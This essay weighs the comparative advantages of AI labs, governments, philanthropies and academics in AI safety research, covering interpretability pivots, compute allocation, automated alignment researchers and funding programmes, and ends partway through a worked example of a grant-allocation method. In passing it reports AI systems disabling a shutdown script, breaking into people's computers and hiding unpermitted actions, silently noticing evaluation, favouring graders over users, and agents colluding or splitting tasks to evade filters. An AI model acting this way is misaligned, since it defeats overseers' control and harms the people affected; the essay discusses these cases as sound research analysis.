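Some experiments are impossible without a lab's records. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more, which suggests that this kind of training can teach a model to please whoever scores it. OpenAI's released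 models would have been a poor substitute because they differ from each other in many other ways. Apollo is a separate organisation, so a lab can give outsiders this access if it chooses.

Much of what labs see first becomes public later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Any funder can now respond by backing other ways to monitor models.

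A lab's head start can still matter a great deal. Suppose a problem first appears in an unreleased model, becomes dangerous a year later, and takes nine months to fix. The lab could start immediately and finish with three months to spare, but an outside team that can't start until the lab publishes its evidence six months later will finish three months too late.

However, a lab mostly sees its own models, and only current ones. Its early evidence is most useful for research that assumes future systems will resemble present ones. That evidence is much less useful for judging whether a mathematical theory of learning will help with different kinds of systems, so a lab may have little or no knowledge advantage over the theory foundation in the foundation's own subject.

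### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's activations into many features in the hope that people can interpret each one. It kept improving how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original activations, but could not tell whether this made the technique more useful. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of 2024.

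The team learned more about sparse autoencoders once it tried them on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks chosen to track a longer-term safety goal. It had predicted that a classifier built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved largely false. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team cut back this work because the technique did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

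The team gives comparative advantage as one reason for its new direction. Nanda says it starts with everything that might help advanced AI go well and keeps only what seems essential. It then narrows the list to problems that suit interpretability researchers, and finally to those it can study on today's models. The skills it has in mind include working directly with a model's internals, investigating why a model did something, and avoiding the many mistakes that are easy to make in such investigations.

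Interpretability researchers at a university could have all of these skills, so most of this advantage comes from the profession rather than the lab, and it mainly helps with execution. The lab itself provides access. For example, the team has been reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 and finding a lot of strange behaviour, which is evidence about what problems deserve attention.

Some of the team's work didn't need access to a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always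 complied. Nanda, Engels and colleagues add that simple methods like these may be even more helpful to researchers outside the labs, who have less compute.

One commenter on the announcement objected to comparative advantage itself, arguing that people who ask where they have an edge, and what will pay off within ten years, steer away from major discoveries. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had worked it out. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so researchers should favour these if they think they could be enough. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

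This disagreement is hard to settle with the team's evidence. Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a project shows promise, and treats any extension as a deliberate choice. That should save a lot of time on bad ideas, but it could also end a good project that needs two years. A lab that relied only on such checks would tend to leave slower research to others, even if its staff could judge it well.

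Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. If so, a leading team with privileged access still spent a year on a technique that an outsider already doubted. The team did learn which tasks the technique was good for, which is more specific than what the critic had predicted. But it learned this by comparing the technique with simpler methods, which researchers can also do on openly available models.

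### Anthropic's new interpretability priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had mainly worked on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

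Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what Anthropic now needs. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who monitor only the written text may miss problems. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which Lindsey calls a natural question for interpretability. This is close to an argument from comparative advantage. The team's access also matters, because it lets the team examine the model and the circumstances behind an incident.

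One tool behind this work is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards informative descriptions because losing too much information makes the reconstruction worse. It does not directly reward truthfulness or readability, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

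The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Before the release, only people with access to the model could have found these cases. The researchers then published their code, along with trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so outsiders can use and improve the method even though they cannot repeat the original audit.

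Two leading teams have turned away from complete reverse-engineering, but not independently. Nanda and colleagues used the Lindsey team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of their announcement. A funder should therefore count the teams' agreement as less than two separate opinions. It still carries more weight than an information cascade would, because the teams shared their reasons and each had tried the older approach for years.

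Now that both teams have left complete reverse-engineering, fewer researchers work on it. An outside funder's next dollar may do more good there than before if the teams left because they had shorter deadlines, but not if they left because the problem is nearly impossible. Both reasons seem to have influenced each team, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out success with more time and investment.

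### Anthropic's suggestions for outsiders

A lab could help others by telling them which problems it would leave to them. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) comes close to doing this. Members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team each described problems they considered important, and the team sorted the answers into categories. The team wanted to suggest work that AI developers would find useful, and says it lacks the capacity to pursue many of the directions itself.

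The recommendations cover much of the field, including better measures of AI capabilities, tests of whether a model's written reasoning is honest, and ways to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. One passage divides the work by who is suited to it. Anthropic thinks that tests of whether a model could help make weapons of mass destruction belong in secure facilities and need coordination with governments. On mechanistic interpretability, it refers readers to its team's blog and says there is plenty of room for other ways to study how models think.

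Knowing what research Anthropic would like done does not show outsiders what they would do comparatively well, since Anthropic could lack capacity equally in every area. To allocate work by comparative advantage, Anthropic would have to say where its own staff gain most from access to its models, then point outsiders towards problems where access matters least. A university team could reasonably make that choice for itself, for example by picking the theory of oversight over monitors for a commercial model, even if Anthropic's staff ranked both equally highly.

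The recommendations still give researchers some of the lab's private knowledge, and those who follow them have a better chance that a developer will use their results. But if hundreds of researchers take their topics from the same team, they will also share its mistakes. They would again be following a fashion leader, although this one has published its opinions in some detail.

### Insight or commercial interest?

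Labs may favour certain research because they know more about it, or because it serves their business. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined what labs publish. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

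Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which developers mostly do before they release a model. Attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. The researchers also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

Knowing more than outsiders can explain why AI companies study unreleased models, but it doesn't explain why they publish so little about real-world use. They can see how millions of people use their products, which no university can, so they would write a great deal about this if they published on what they knew best. Commercial interest is a plausible reason they don't, since research on addictive features or copyright could help people sue, and customers' privacy is another. Companies may also study these subjects without publishing,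 and many of their safety researchers think that losing control of advanced AI would be far worse than the harms from existing products.

ARM Fund has charged that labs prefer safety work that helps them make money. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a broader version of that charge from Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate. Calvin had listed conduct by Anthropic that seemed at odds with its stated concerns, such as spending heavily on faster AI development and dropping an earlier commitment to slow down if it could not show that its models were safe enough.

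Amodei replied that over the previous year the company's costly safety measures far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. He cited its support for California's AI safety law, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its delay of the Mythos model, among others. He also argued that a lab can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the measures were costly but thinks that in several cases the company had to take them for other reasons.

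Costly measures are good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence that it chooses the right research, because a company can be sincere and still overrate the work it is good at. The argument for staying at the frontier is also hard to test, since Anthropic could use it to justify almost anything that keeps the company competitive.

One item on Calvin's list bears on research priorities. After incidents in which Claude broke into real people's systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the matter better. The obvious response to a misconfiguration is to build more secure test environments, whereas misaligned goals would make alignment research look more urgent. Anthropic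 had the best evidence about the cause, but it had a strong interest in the less alarming explanation.

Outsiders find such interpretations hard to check. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities increasingly struggle to reproduce or challenge findings about models that companies keep private. A funder should therefore give more weight to a lab's evidence when the lab has published the data, has let outside assessors see it, or has reached a conclusion that hurts its own business. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 partly meets the last condition, because it gave readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's own safety tests.

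### Moving compute into safety research

Compute is the advantage that labs could most easily put to greater use. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where such compute should come from. A lab can take it from the customers who pay for its models, or from capability research, which makes the models more powerful.

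Gan's example begins when AI can do the work of a programmer and ends when it outperforms top experts. The lab puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers, and reaches the end in 18 months. In the baseline, capability grows at this rate:

pace = research productivity × √(compute used for capability research)

Halving the capability share slows progress to 71 per cent of its former pace. Some danger builds up every month that a powerful model exists, and some comes with every increase in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. It may delay any stage of progress by up to 12 months and reduce the services customers receive during the period by up to 11.5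 per cent.

Labs can take compute for safety research from customers without delaying new capabilities. If they take it from capability research instead, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for the best models and for the compute that capability research will free up when it ends. Which choice harms customers less depends largely on how much of that freed-up compute they could use.

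If customers could use all of it, their share would jump from 45 to 95 per cent at the end of the period, so every month of delay would do a lot of harm. Customers should then give up compute for safety. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45 per cent, delay would do little harm, and capability research should give up compute too. The recommendation changes when customers' later share is about 63.5 per cent.

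If most of the safety work is done early, with compute that would otherwise serve customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If Gan assumes a starting chance of 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. In both cases, the total danger over the period falls by nearly half. Cutting capability research as well would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. Early safety work does more good because knowledge gained in the first month makes all the later months safer.

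The answer depends on how the lab uses its compute now. Capability research becomes the better source of compute once it uses more than 64 per cent of the total, because a cut of a given size then causes less delay. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. However, that figure could include safety research and other internal work, and if these came to more than 9 per cent of the total, capability research could be below 64 per cent. A regulator willing to take more from customers should also turn to capability research, since each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

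Gan also finds that the regulator would lose little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable. Much real safety research may do so, and a regulator would struggle to tell which does.

The probabilities of catastrophe are assumptions, so the fall from 75 to 51 per cent is not a forecast. The example also covers only one lab and represents its competitors with a 12-month limit on delay. Most importantly for funders, Gan treats all safety research as a single stock of knowledge. The results therefore can't show whether extra compute should go to interpretability, evaluations or other research, and a lab with poor judgement could waste it.

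One part of the model does bear on that choice. If much safety progress would happen without dedicated compute, slowing capability research becomes more attractive because it gives that progress more time. Theory can probably advance without such compute more easily than large experiments can. A lab that expected mathematicians to find the answer would therefore have more reason to slow down and less reason to give them a fifth of its chips.

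### When AI does the safety research

Labs increasingly use AI to do research. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI can replace much of a researcher's labour, compute should become more important to safety research, and some kinds of human expertise less important.

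The best evidence on safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and gave them ten known failures to fix, including deception and flattery. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small scale and used the scores on public safety tests to improve it. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests.

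The best automated methods beat the human ones. They also worked on a test the automated researchers had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The comparison favours AI in one respect, because eight hours is a short time for a human research project. But the cost of human time is one reason to automate the work.

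These experiments did not need a lab's computing clusters. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one high-end chip, which costs a few dollars to rent. The total would be higher, since the automated researchers made repeated attempts and Claude's work also costs money, but a small foundation could probably afford a project like this. A lab keeps an advantage when the experiments are much larger, or when it can use a better automated researcher that it hasn't released.

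Automation can also replace large groups of outside testers. Anthropic pays members of the public to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a method that would find at least as much as its several hundred participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system for testing its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic judged the result itself. If the system works as well as Anthropic believes, outsiders who only search for more jailbreaks of this kind will add less than they used to.

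Human judgement may become more valuable even as human labour becomes less so. In an advertisement for a residency for senior people from other technical fields, Anthropic (2026) says that the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in AI research. The residency offers the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and does not require experience in machine learning. This is evidence that one lab will pay for such judgement, but not that mathematicians or physicists judge AI safety research well.

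Judgement could matter more because AI will give funders more proposals to choose from. In the earlier example of picking one proposal from ten, judging theory well instead of poorly gave an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations. If AI produces 100 proposals for the same single grant, that advantage grows to 1.0.

Frontier labs lose that lead if everyone can easily measure success. A lab, a foundation and a student can use a public test of deception to rank a hundred methods equally well, so none of them knows better than the others which to choose. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, humans had already chosen the failures, and the tests that defined success came from earlier research.

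Other safety problems have no such tests. Chen and colleagues' examples are scalable oversight and finding out what a model really knows. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who warn that automated researchers could be dangerous on problems like these because their mistakes may go unnoticed. With enough compute, a lab could produce thousands of plausible results on such a problem, and would then depend on the few people who could tell which were right.

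## Where do philanthropies, governments and academics have an advantage?

Outside institutions can't match the labs' computing power or see their models first, but much safety research requires neither. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies a $7.5 million grant for outside work partly by arguing that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research. It mentions conceptual and theoretical work, and calls for some research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. Acting on this admission cost OpenAI little, since the grant is small for a company of its size. OpenAI doesn't say who does have the advantage, and four programmes give different answers.

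| Programme | Main backers | Money | What it bets on | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | Up to $160m | Theory, with AI doing much of the work | Recruiting |
| Multi-agent safety fund | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others | Up to $10m | Failures that appear when agents interact | Awards due in autumn 2026 |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners | £27m | Methods from other disciplines | Closed to applications |
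| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59m | Mathematical proof that systems are safe | Due to end in late 2027 |

### Resolution's bet on theory and automation

Resolution, which started in June 2026 under the name Sequent, looks for principled reasons to expect an AI system that behaves well in training to also behave well in situations nobody can easily control. Its founders think the labs' methods often work but give little warning of when they will fail. They plan to pursue several kinds of theory at once, including scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, and to use AI heavily for proofs and experiments. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

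The founders claim an advantage in recruiting theorists and combining their ideas. Irving did important early work on training models on human feedback, now the main alignment technique, and Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Murfet's theory may show when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight might supply. Separate organisations that exchanged such ideas only every six months would do so about six times if superintelligence arrived in three years.

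Working so closely could also lead everyone into the same mistake. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who saw all of one another's results sometimes gave up the better method too early. Resolution plans to give each research director considerable freedom over their team's direction, hiring and culture. That should reduce the risk, although all the directors will report to Irving.

Resolution's founders say that none of their ideas is highly likely to succeed alone, so the case for Resolution depends on having several. Five independent lines of work with a 10 per cent chance each would give a 41 per cent chance of at least one success. But Resolution's lines of work all rely on automation, so they are not independent. If automation has an even chance of working, and each of the five lines has a 20 per cent chance when it does and none when it doesn't, the chance of at least one success falls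 to 34 per cent. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time. Models are worse than the best researchers at judging which theorem to prove, and mistakes of judgement are hard to catch.

Resolution's founders could have joined a lab, where they would have had access to its models and seen how it trained them. They chose independence because they may find only obstacles, which are easier to speak out about from outside. They also feared that urgent work on current systems would gradually crowd out everything else at a lab. Labs may share their best models only with outside organisations that have very good security, but Resolution is large enough to spread the cost of that security over many projects.

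Coefficient Giving's chief executive called its grant to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient could instead have used the money to fund about 265 grants of the average size that the UK's Alignment Project awarded. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed grant in six weeks. That speed makes sense if Coefficient already knew the founders' work well, but it left little time to learn anything new. The last $52 million depends on hiring and computing conditions, which measure Resolution's growth but not the quality of its research.

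Hiring also makes the grant's effect look larger than it is. Resolution's first staff came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, the nonprofit where Murfet and Hoogland worked, and most of them would have studied alignment anyway. The founders admit they may take experienced people whom other new organisations need, and they don't plan to hire researchers who require a lot of mentoring.

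Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI risk, debated Irving in August 2026. He said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). If Yudkowsky is right, Resolution is unlikely to find a solution, but clear proof of an obstacle could still persuade people to slow down.

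Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that an automated alignment researcher is so similar to an automated capabilities researcher that Resolution could end up making AI more powerful. He also fears that Resolution will become the center of principled alignment research while discouraging unusual thinking. Ngo has a personal stake in the second criticism, because Resolution offered him a job and then withdrew the offer over his public political opinions. Its leaders feared that he would put off other recruits, and at least one commenter thought they were right to worry. But his first criticism predates the dispute, since he sent Resolution a document about the dangers of automation during the interviews. Resolution is too new for its research to show whether either criticism is right.

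### Looking for neglected ideas

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, looks for promising ideas that few people are working on, often in fields such as neuroscience, and tries several of them. Its agenda, *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (2023), bases this strategy on the view that the range of plausible approaches is large and mostly unexplored.

One of these ideas comes from research on empathy, which suggests that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own experiences and to those of others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make their activations on prompts about themselves more like those on matching prompts about someone else. In the test scenario, a burglar who wants the more valuable of two objects asks which room to go to, and the model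 can deceive the burglar by naming the wrong one. The training cut deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in a small model, and from 100 to 2.7 per cent in a much larger one.

These reductions are large, but the test is narrow. Many people would want a model to lie to a burglar, and the result is weak evidence that the training would stop a more capable model from hiding its own plan. The result does show that a cheap trial can turn an unfamiliar idea into one other researchers can test.

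It doesn't show that neglected ideas are usually worth trying. Out of 100 ideas that nobody is working on, perhaps five are good. If a cheap trial passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad, 23 will pass and only four of those will be good. The usefulness of AE Studio's method therefore depends on how well the company chooses ideas before the trial and interprets the results afterwards, and it would need an epistemic advantage in those two tasks.

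### Problems that no single company owns

Some areas get little funding because no company has enough reason to work on them. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that the joint fund supports multi-agent research because agents that are safe individually may still fail together. For example, someone could divide a dangerous task among several agents so that each one's safety filter checks only a harmless step. Agents could also collude, or pass an attack from one to the next. A lab that tests its models one at a time would miss all of these failures.

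The funders expect companies to solve some of these problems for commercial reasons and to leave others alone. For instance, new protocols for communication between agents tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security, and they will be hard to replace once everyone depends on them. The fund therefore wants researchers to test and strengthen existing protocols. It excludes research on the safety of single agents, which other programmes cover, and solutions that need one party to control every agent. The second exclusion rules out many of the methods a lab would most naturally use.

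The funders' advantage is mostly their position between companies, although they also know the subject. The three documents that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all partners in the fund. So their agreement is not much independent evidence that the area deserves money, but people who have studied multi-agent failures for years may well be good at choosing between proposals about them.

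It is harder to say whether the fund is big enough. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. The $10 million would therefore pay for 33 grants at the lower limit or ten at the higher one. Schmidt Sciences wants realistic test environments where many frontier-model agents interact over long periods, and it rules out simple games unless researchers can show that the results carry over to such agents. These requirements make the research more useful but also more expensive. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) set the announcement of recipients for autumn 2026, so the projects have had almost no time to produce results.

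### What a government institute can see

A government institute can compare the unreleased models of competing companies, if the companies let it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* tells prospective recruits that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. Suppose a lab finds a fault in its newest model and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the cause is a training method the whole industry uses. If the method is the cause, each rival's new model has a 90 per cent chance of showing the same fault. If it isn't, the chance is 10 per cent. An institute that also finds the fault in two rivals' unreleased models can be 97 per cent sure that the method is the cause. The lab could not make this comparison until its rivals released their models.

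Governments also have classified information. An intelligence agency may know what kind of weapon a hostile group is trying to build, which would help testers decide which of a model's abilities to worry about. But outsiders can't check secret evidence, so a philanthropy may have to take a government's advice on trust.

The Alignment Project makes little use of either advantage. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes it as a way to bring ideas from many disciplines into alignment. More than 800 people or teams applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 of them to submit full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and used expert reviewers and a moderation board to choose 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which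 announced the awards on 20 February 2026. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

This process gave UK AISI a detailed picture of who wanted to work on alignment and what they would do. OpenAI, which supplied about a fifth of the money, let the institute choose the projects and said one reason was that the institute already had a pool of reviewed proposals. A lab that pays for research without choosing it gives up some control but avoids having to judge fields it may not understand. The arrangement also makes the grants more independent of OpenAI than its share of the budget might suggest.

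In February, UK AISI planned to open a second round in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. By the time it said this, Irving, its former chief scientist, and several members of the alignment team that ran the project had left to start Resolution. The departures may have contributed to the change, but so may a new budget or new priorities.

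When staff left the institute, they took some of its knowledge with them. People who had read hundreds of alignment proposals now work for a nonprofit that has its own small budget for grants. The institute still has access to models, which depends more on its position than on any one employee. A funder that relies on an institution's advantage in knowledge should find out whether that advantage comes from the institution or from four or five people who could resign.

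### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how progress in one subject can make knowledge of another out of date. It started in 2024 with a plan to show that advanced AI could do useful work in places such as energy grids while staying within mathematical guarantees of safety. Its supporters hoped this would lead to wide agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. A formal proof covers every case its assumptions allow, whereas an ordinary software test tries only a limited number.

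The original plan included £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA cancelled this part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general models would soon have most of the abilities the specialised systems were meant to provide. He already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant, but only realised he could stop the competition when a colleague suggested it.

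Dalrymple was an expert on mathematical guarantees, but the plan also depended on a forecast of AI progress, which the labs were better placed to make. ARIA made up for this with its freedom to change direction. Many public funders would have struggled to abandon a competition so late, and might have spent £18 million on systems that were obsolete within a year. Like the ARPA-E programme directors who could overrule their reviewers, Dalrymple could act on a judgement before he had complete evidence for it.

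Other assumptions failed too. Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start and has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She adds that events have disproved the programme's hope that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA dropped a planned competition for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where the need is more urgent and results come sooner.

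The £18 million now pays for open-source tools that many AI agents can use at once to write software together with proofs that it works. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so AI can search for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them. The tools would also be useful to labs, because a proof checker is harder for a model in training to cheat than a set of tests. However, a proof shows only that a system meets its specification. If engineers specify that a firewall must block a list of known attacks, a proof that it meets the specification doesn't show whether it would block an attack missing from the list. For this reason, Ammann wants better ways for people to examine specifications. The programme has already committed all its money for tools and has until the end of 2027 to show what they can do.

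### What academics contribute

Academics can bring methods that AI researchers seldom learn. Cryptographers first defined what it means for a message to be secret from an attacker with limited computing power, then built systems that met the definition. They also proved that some goals were impossible under certain assumptions, which saved others from pursuing them. RESI wants to do the same for AI safety, and to study whether two safe components remain safe when combined. Its founders value testing but point out that while tests can find failures, they cannot show that an important kind of failure is absent.

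The Alignment Project also funds the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One question is what a system should remember, since engineers can deliberately make an AI forget something, which an employer can't do to a person. Another grant funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. Today's training methods can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on.

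These researchers keep their methods and change only the subject, which may spare them some of the loss scientists usually suffer when they move to a new topic. But an economist who understands incentives well may not know whether a language model responds to them as the theory assumes. Such projects probably need a partner who works with models every day. UK AISI's alignment team could supply one, at least while it was intact.

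A professor with a permanent post can also spend ten years on one problem, which the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are now unlikely to do. This advantage is worth less if superintelligence arrives in a few years, as Resolution's founders think it might. Resolution is trying to do theoretical work much faster than universities do, with higher pay and plenty of computing power. If it succeeds, academics will keep an advantage mainly in problems that need unusual expertise, and perhaps in those that AI can't speed up.

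### Outsiders inside the labs

Labs have recently begun giving some outsiders much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

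OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR now has people inside two competing companies. Even if it has to keep each company's secrets from the other, its staff can learn which problems both companies have. Until now, this was mostly an advantage of governments. But unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal right to be there. The companies choose their assessors and could decline to renew an agreement after a damaging report.

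Other institutions will learn only what the assessors publish or can tell them in general terms. An honest report on whether a popular safety method works on the newest models could be more useful to a funder than a year of its own research. A long delay would make the report much less useful, because outside researchers would start work on a new danger only after it had become serious.

Philanthropy can pay for this scrutiny so that the labs don't have to. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. OpenAI gave Redwood access for the investigation, but the grant meant that Redwood did not depend on OpenAI's fees. This is one of the clearest cases of a job that suits outsiders, because a company can't investigate itself independently, however much it knows.

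### A broad call for proposals

Funders can also invite ideas in many areas and see what researchers propose. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, from adversarial testing and interpretability to theory, and planned to spend about $40 million. An even split would have given each area about $1.9 million, slightly more than one per cent of what Resolution may receive.

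A funder that issues a broad call doesn't need to be as sure which area is best, because it can see the applications before dividing the money. It can also reach people it hasn't met. But a broad call mostly attracts projects that existing teams can already describe. It would have been a poor way to create Resolution, whose founders expect the greatest gains from combining separate lines of theory. Coefficient has reason to use both methods, since it is too large to rely on others to keep the field varied.

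Proposals from a broad call are hard to judge. In the earlier example of ten proposals for one grant, the foundation gained three times as much from choosing in the area it knew well as in the one it knew poorly. Coefficient can hire or consult specialists in most of the 21 areas, but the theory foundation, with its few mathematicians, would have to judge about twenty subjects it barely knows.

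## How can a funder use knowledge held by many people?

The theory foundation wouldn't have to judge twenty unfamiliar subjects if it let people who know them choose some of its grants. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general case for this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns temporary, local circumstances. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just become available. People can't send most of this knowledge to a planner as statistics, so Hayek argued that those who have it should make the decisions.

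People with local knowledge need to know how their plans fit with everyone else's, and in a market they learn this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Grantmaking has no price that conveys this information. A mentor may know that a young researcher is unusually good, but not that three donors are about to fund the same person. A funder that wants to use the mentor's knowledge has to both let the mentor decide and tell the mentor what others plan to do.

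### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Jaan Tallinn and other donors, has a method for doing both. It calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes steps like these:

1. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each project, and how this falls as the project receives more.
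2. Each funder makes similar estimates for the evaluators, so that an evaluator the funder trusts more has more money to allocate.
3. A program gives the evaluators turns. On each turn it adds money to the project where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, after counting what everyone has already given.
4. The evaluators discuss the results and change their estimates, and the program runs again. In some rounds the funders can also adjust the final amounts.

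Suppose Ana, a mathematician, and Ben, an experimentalist, each have $300,000 to divide among three projects, in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much good each of them expects from every additional $100,000 given to a project.

| Evaluator and project | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, theory | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana, evaluations | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Ana, security | 1 | 1 | 0 |
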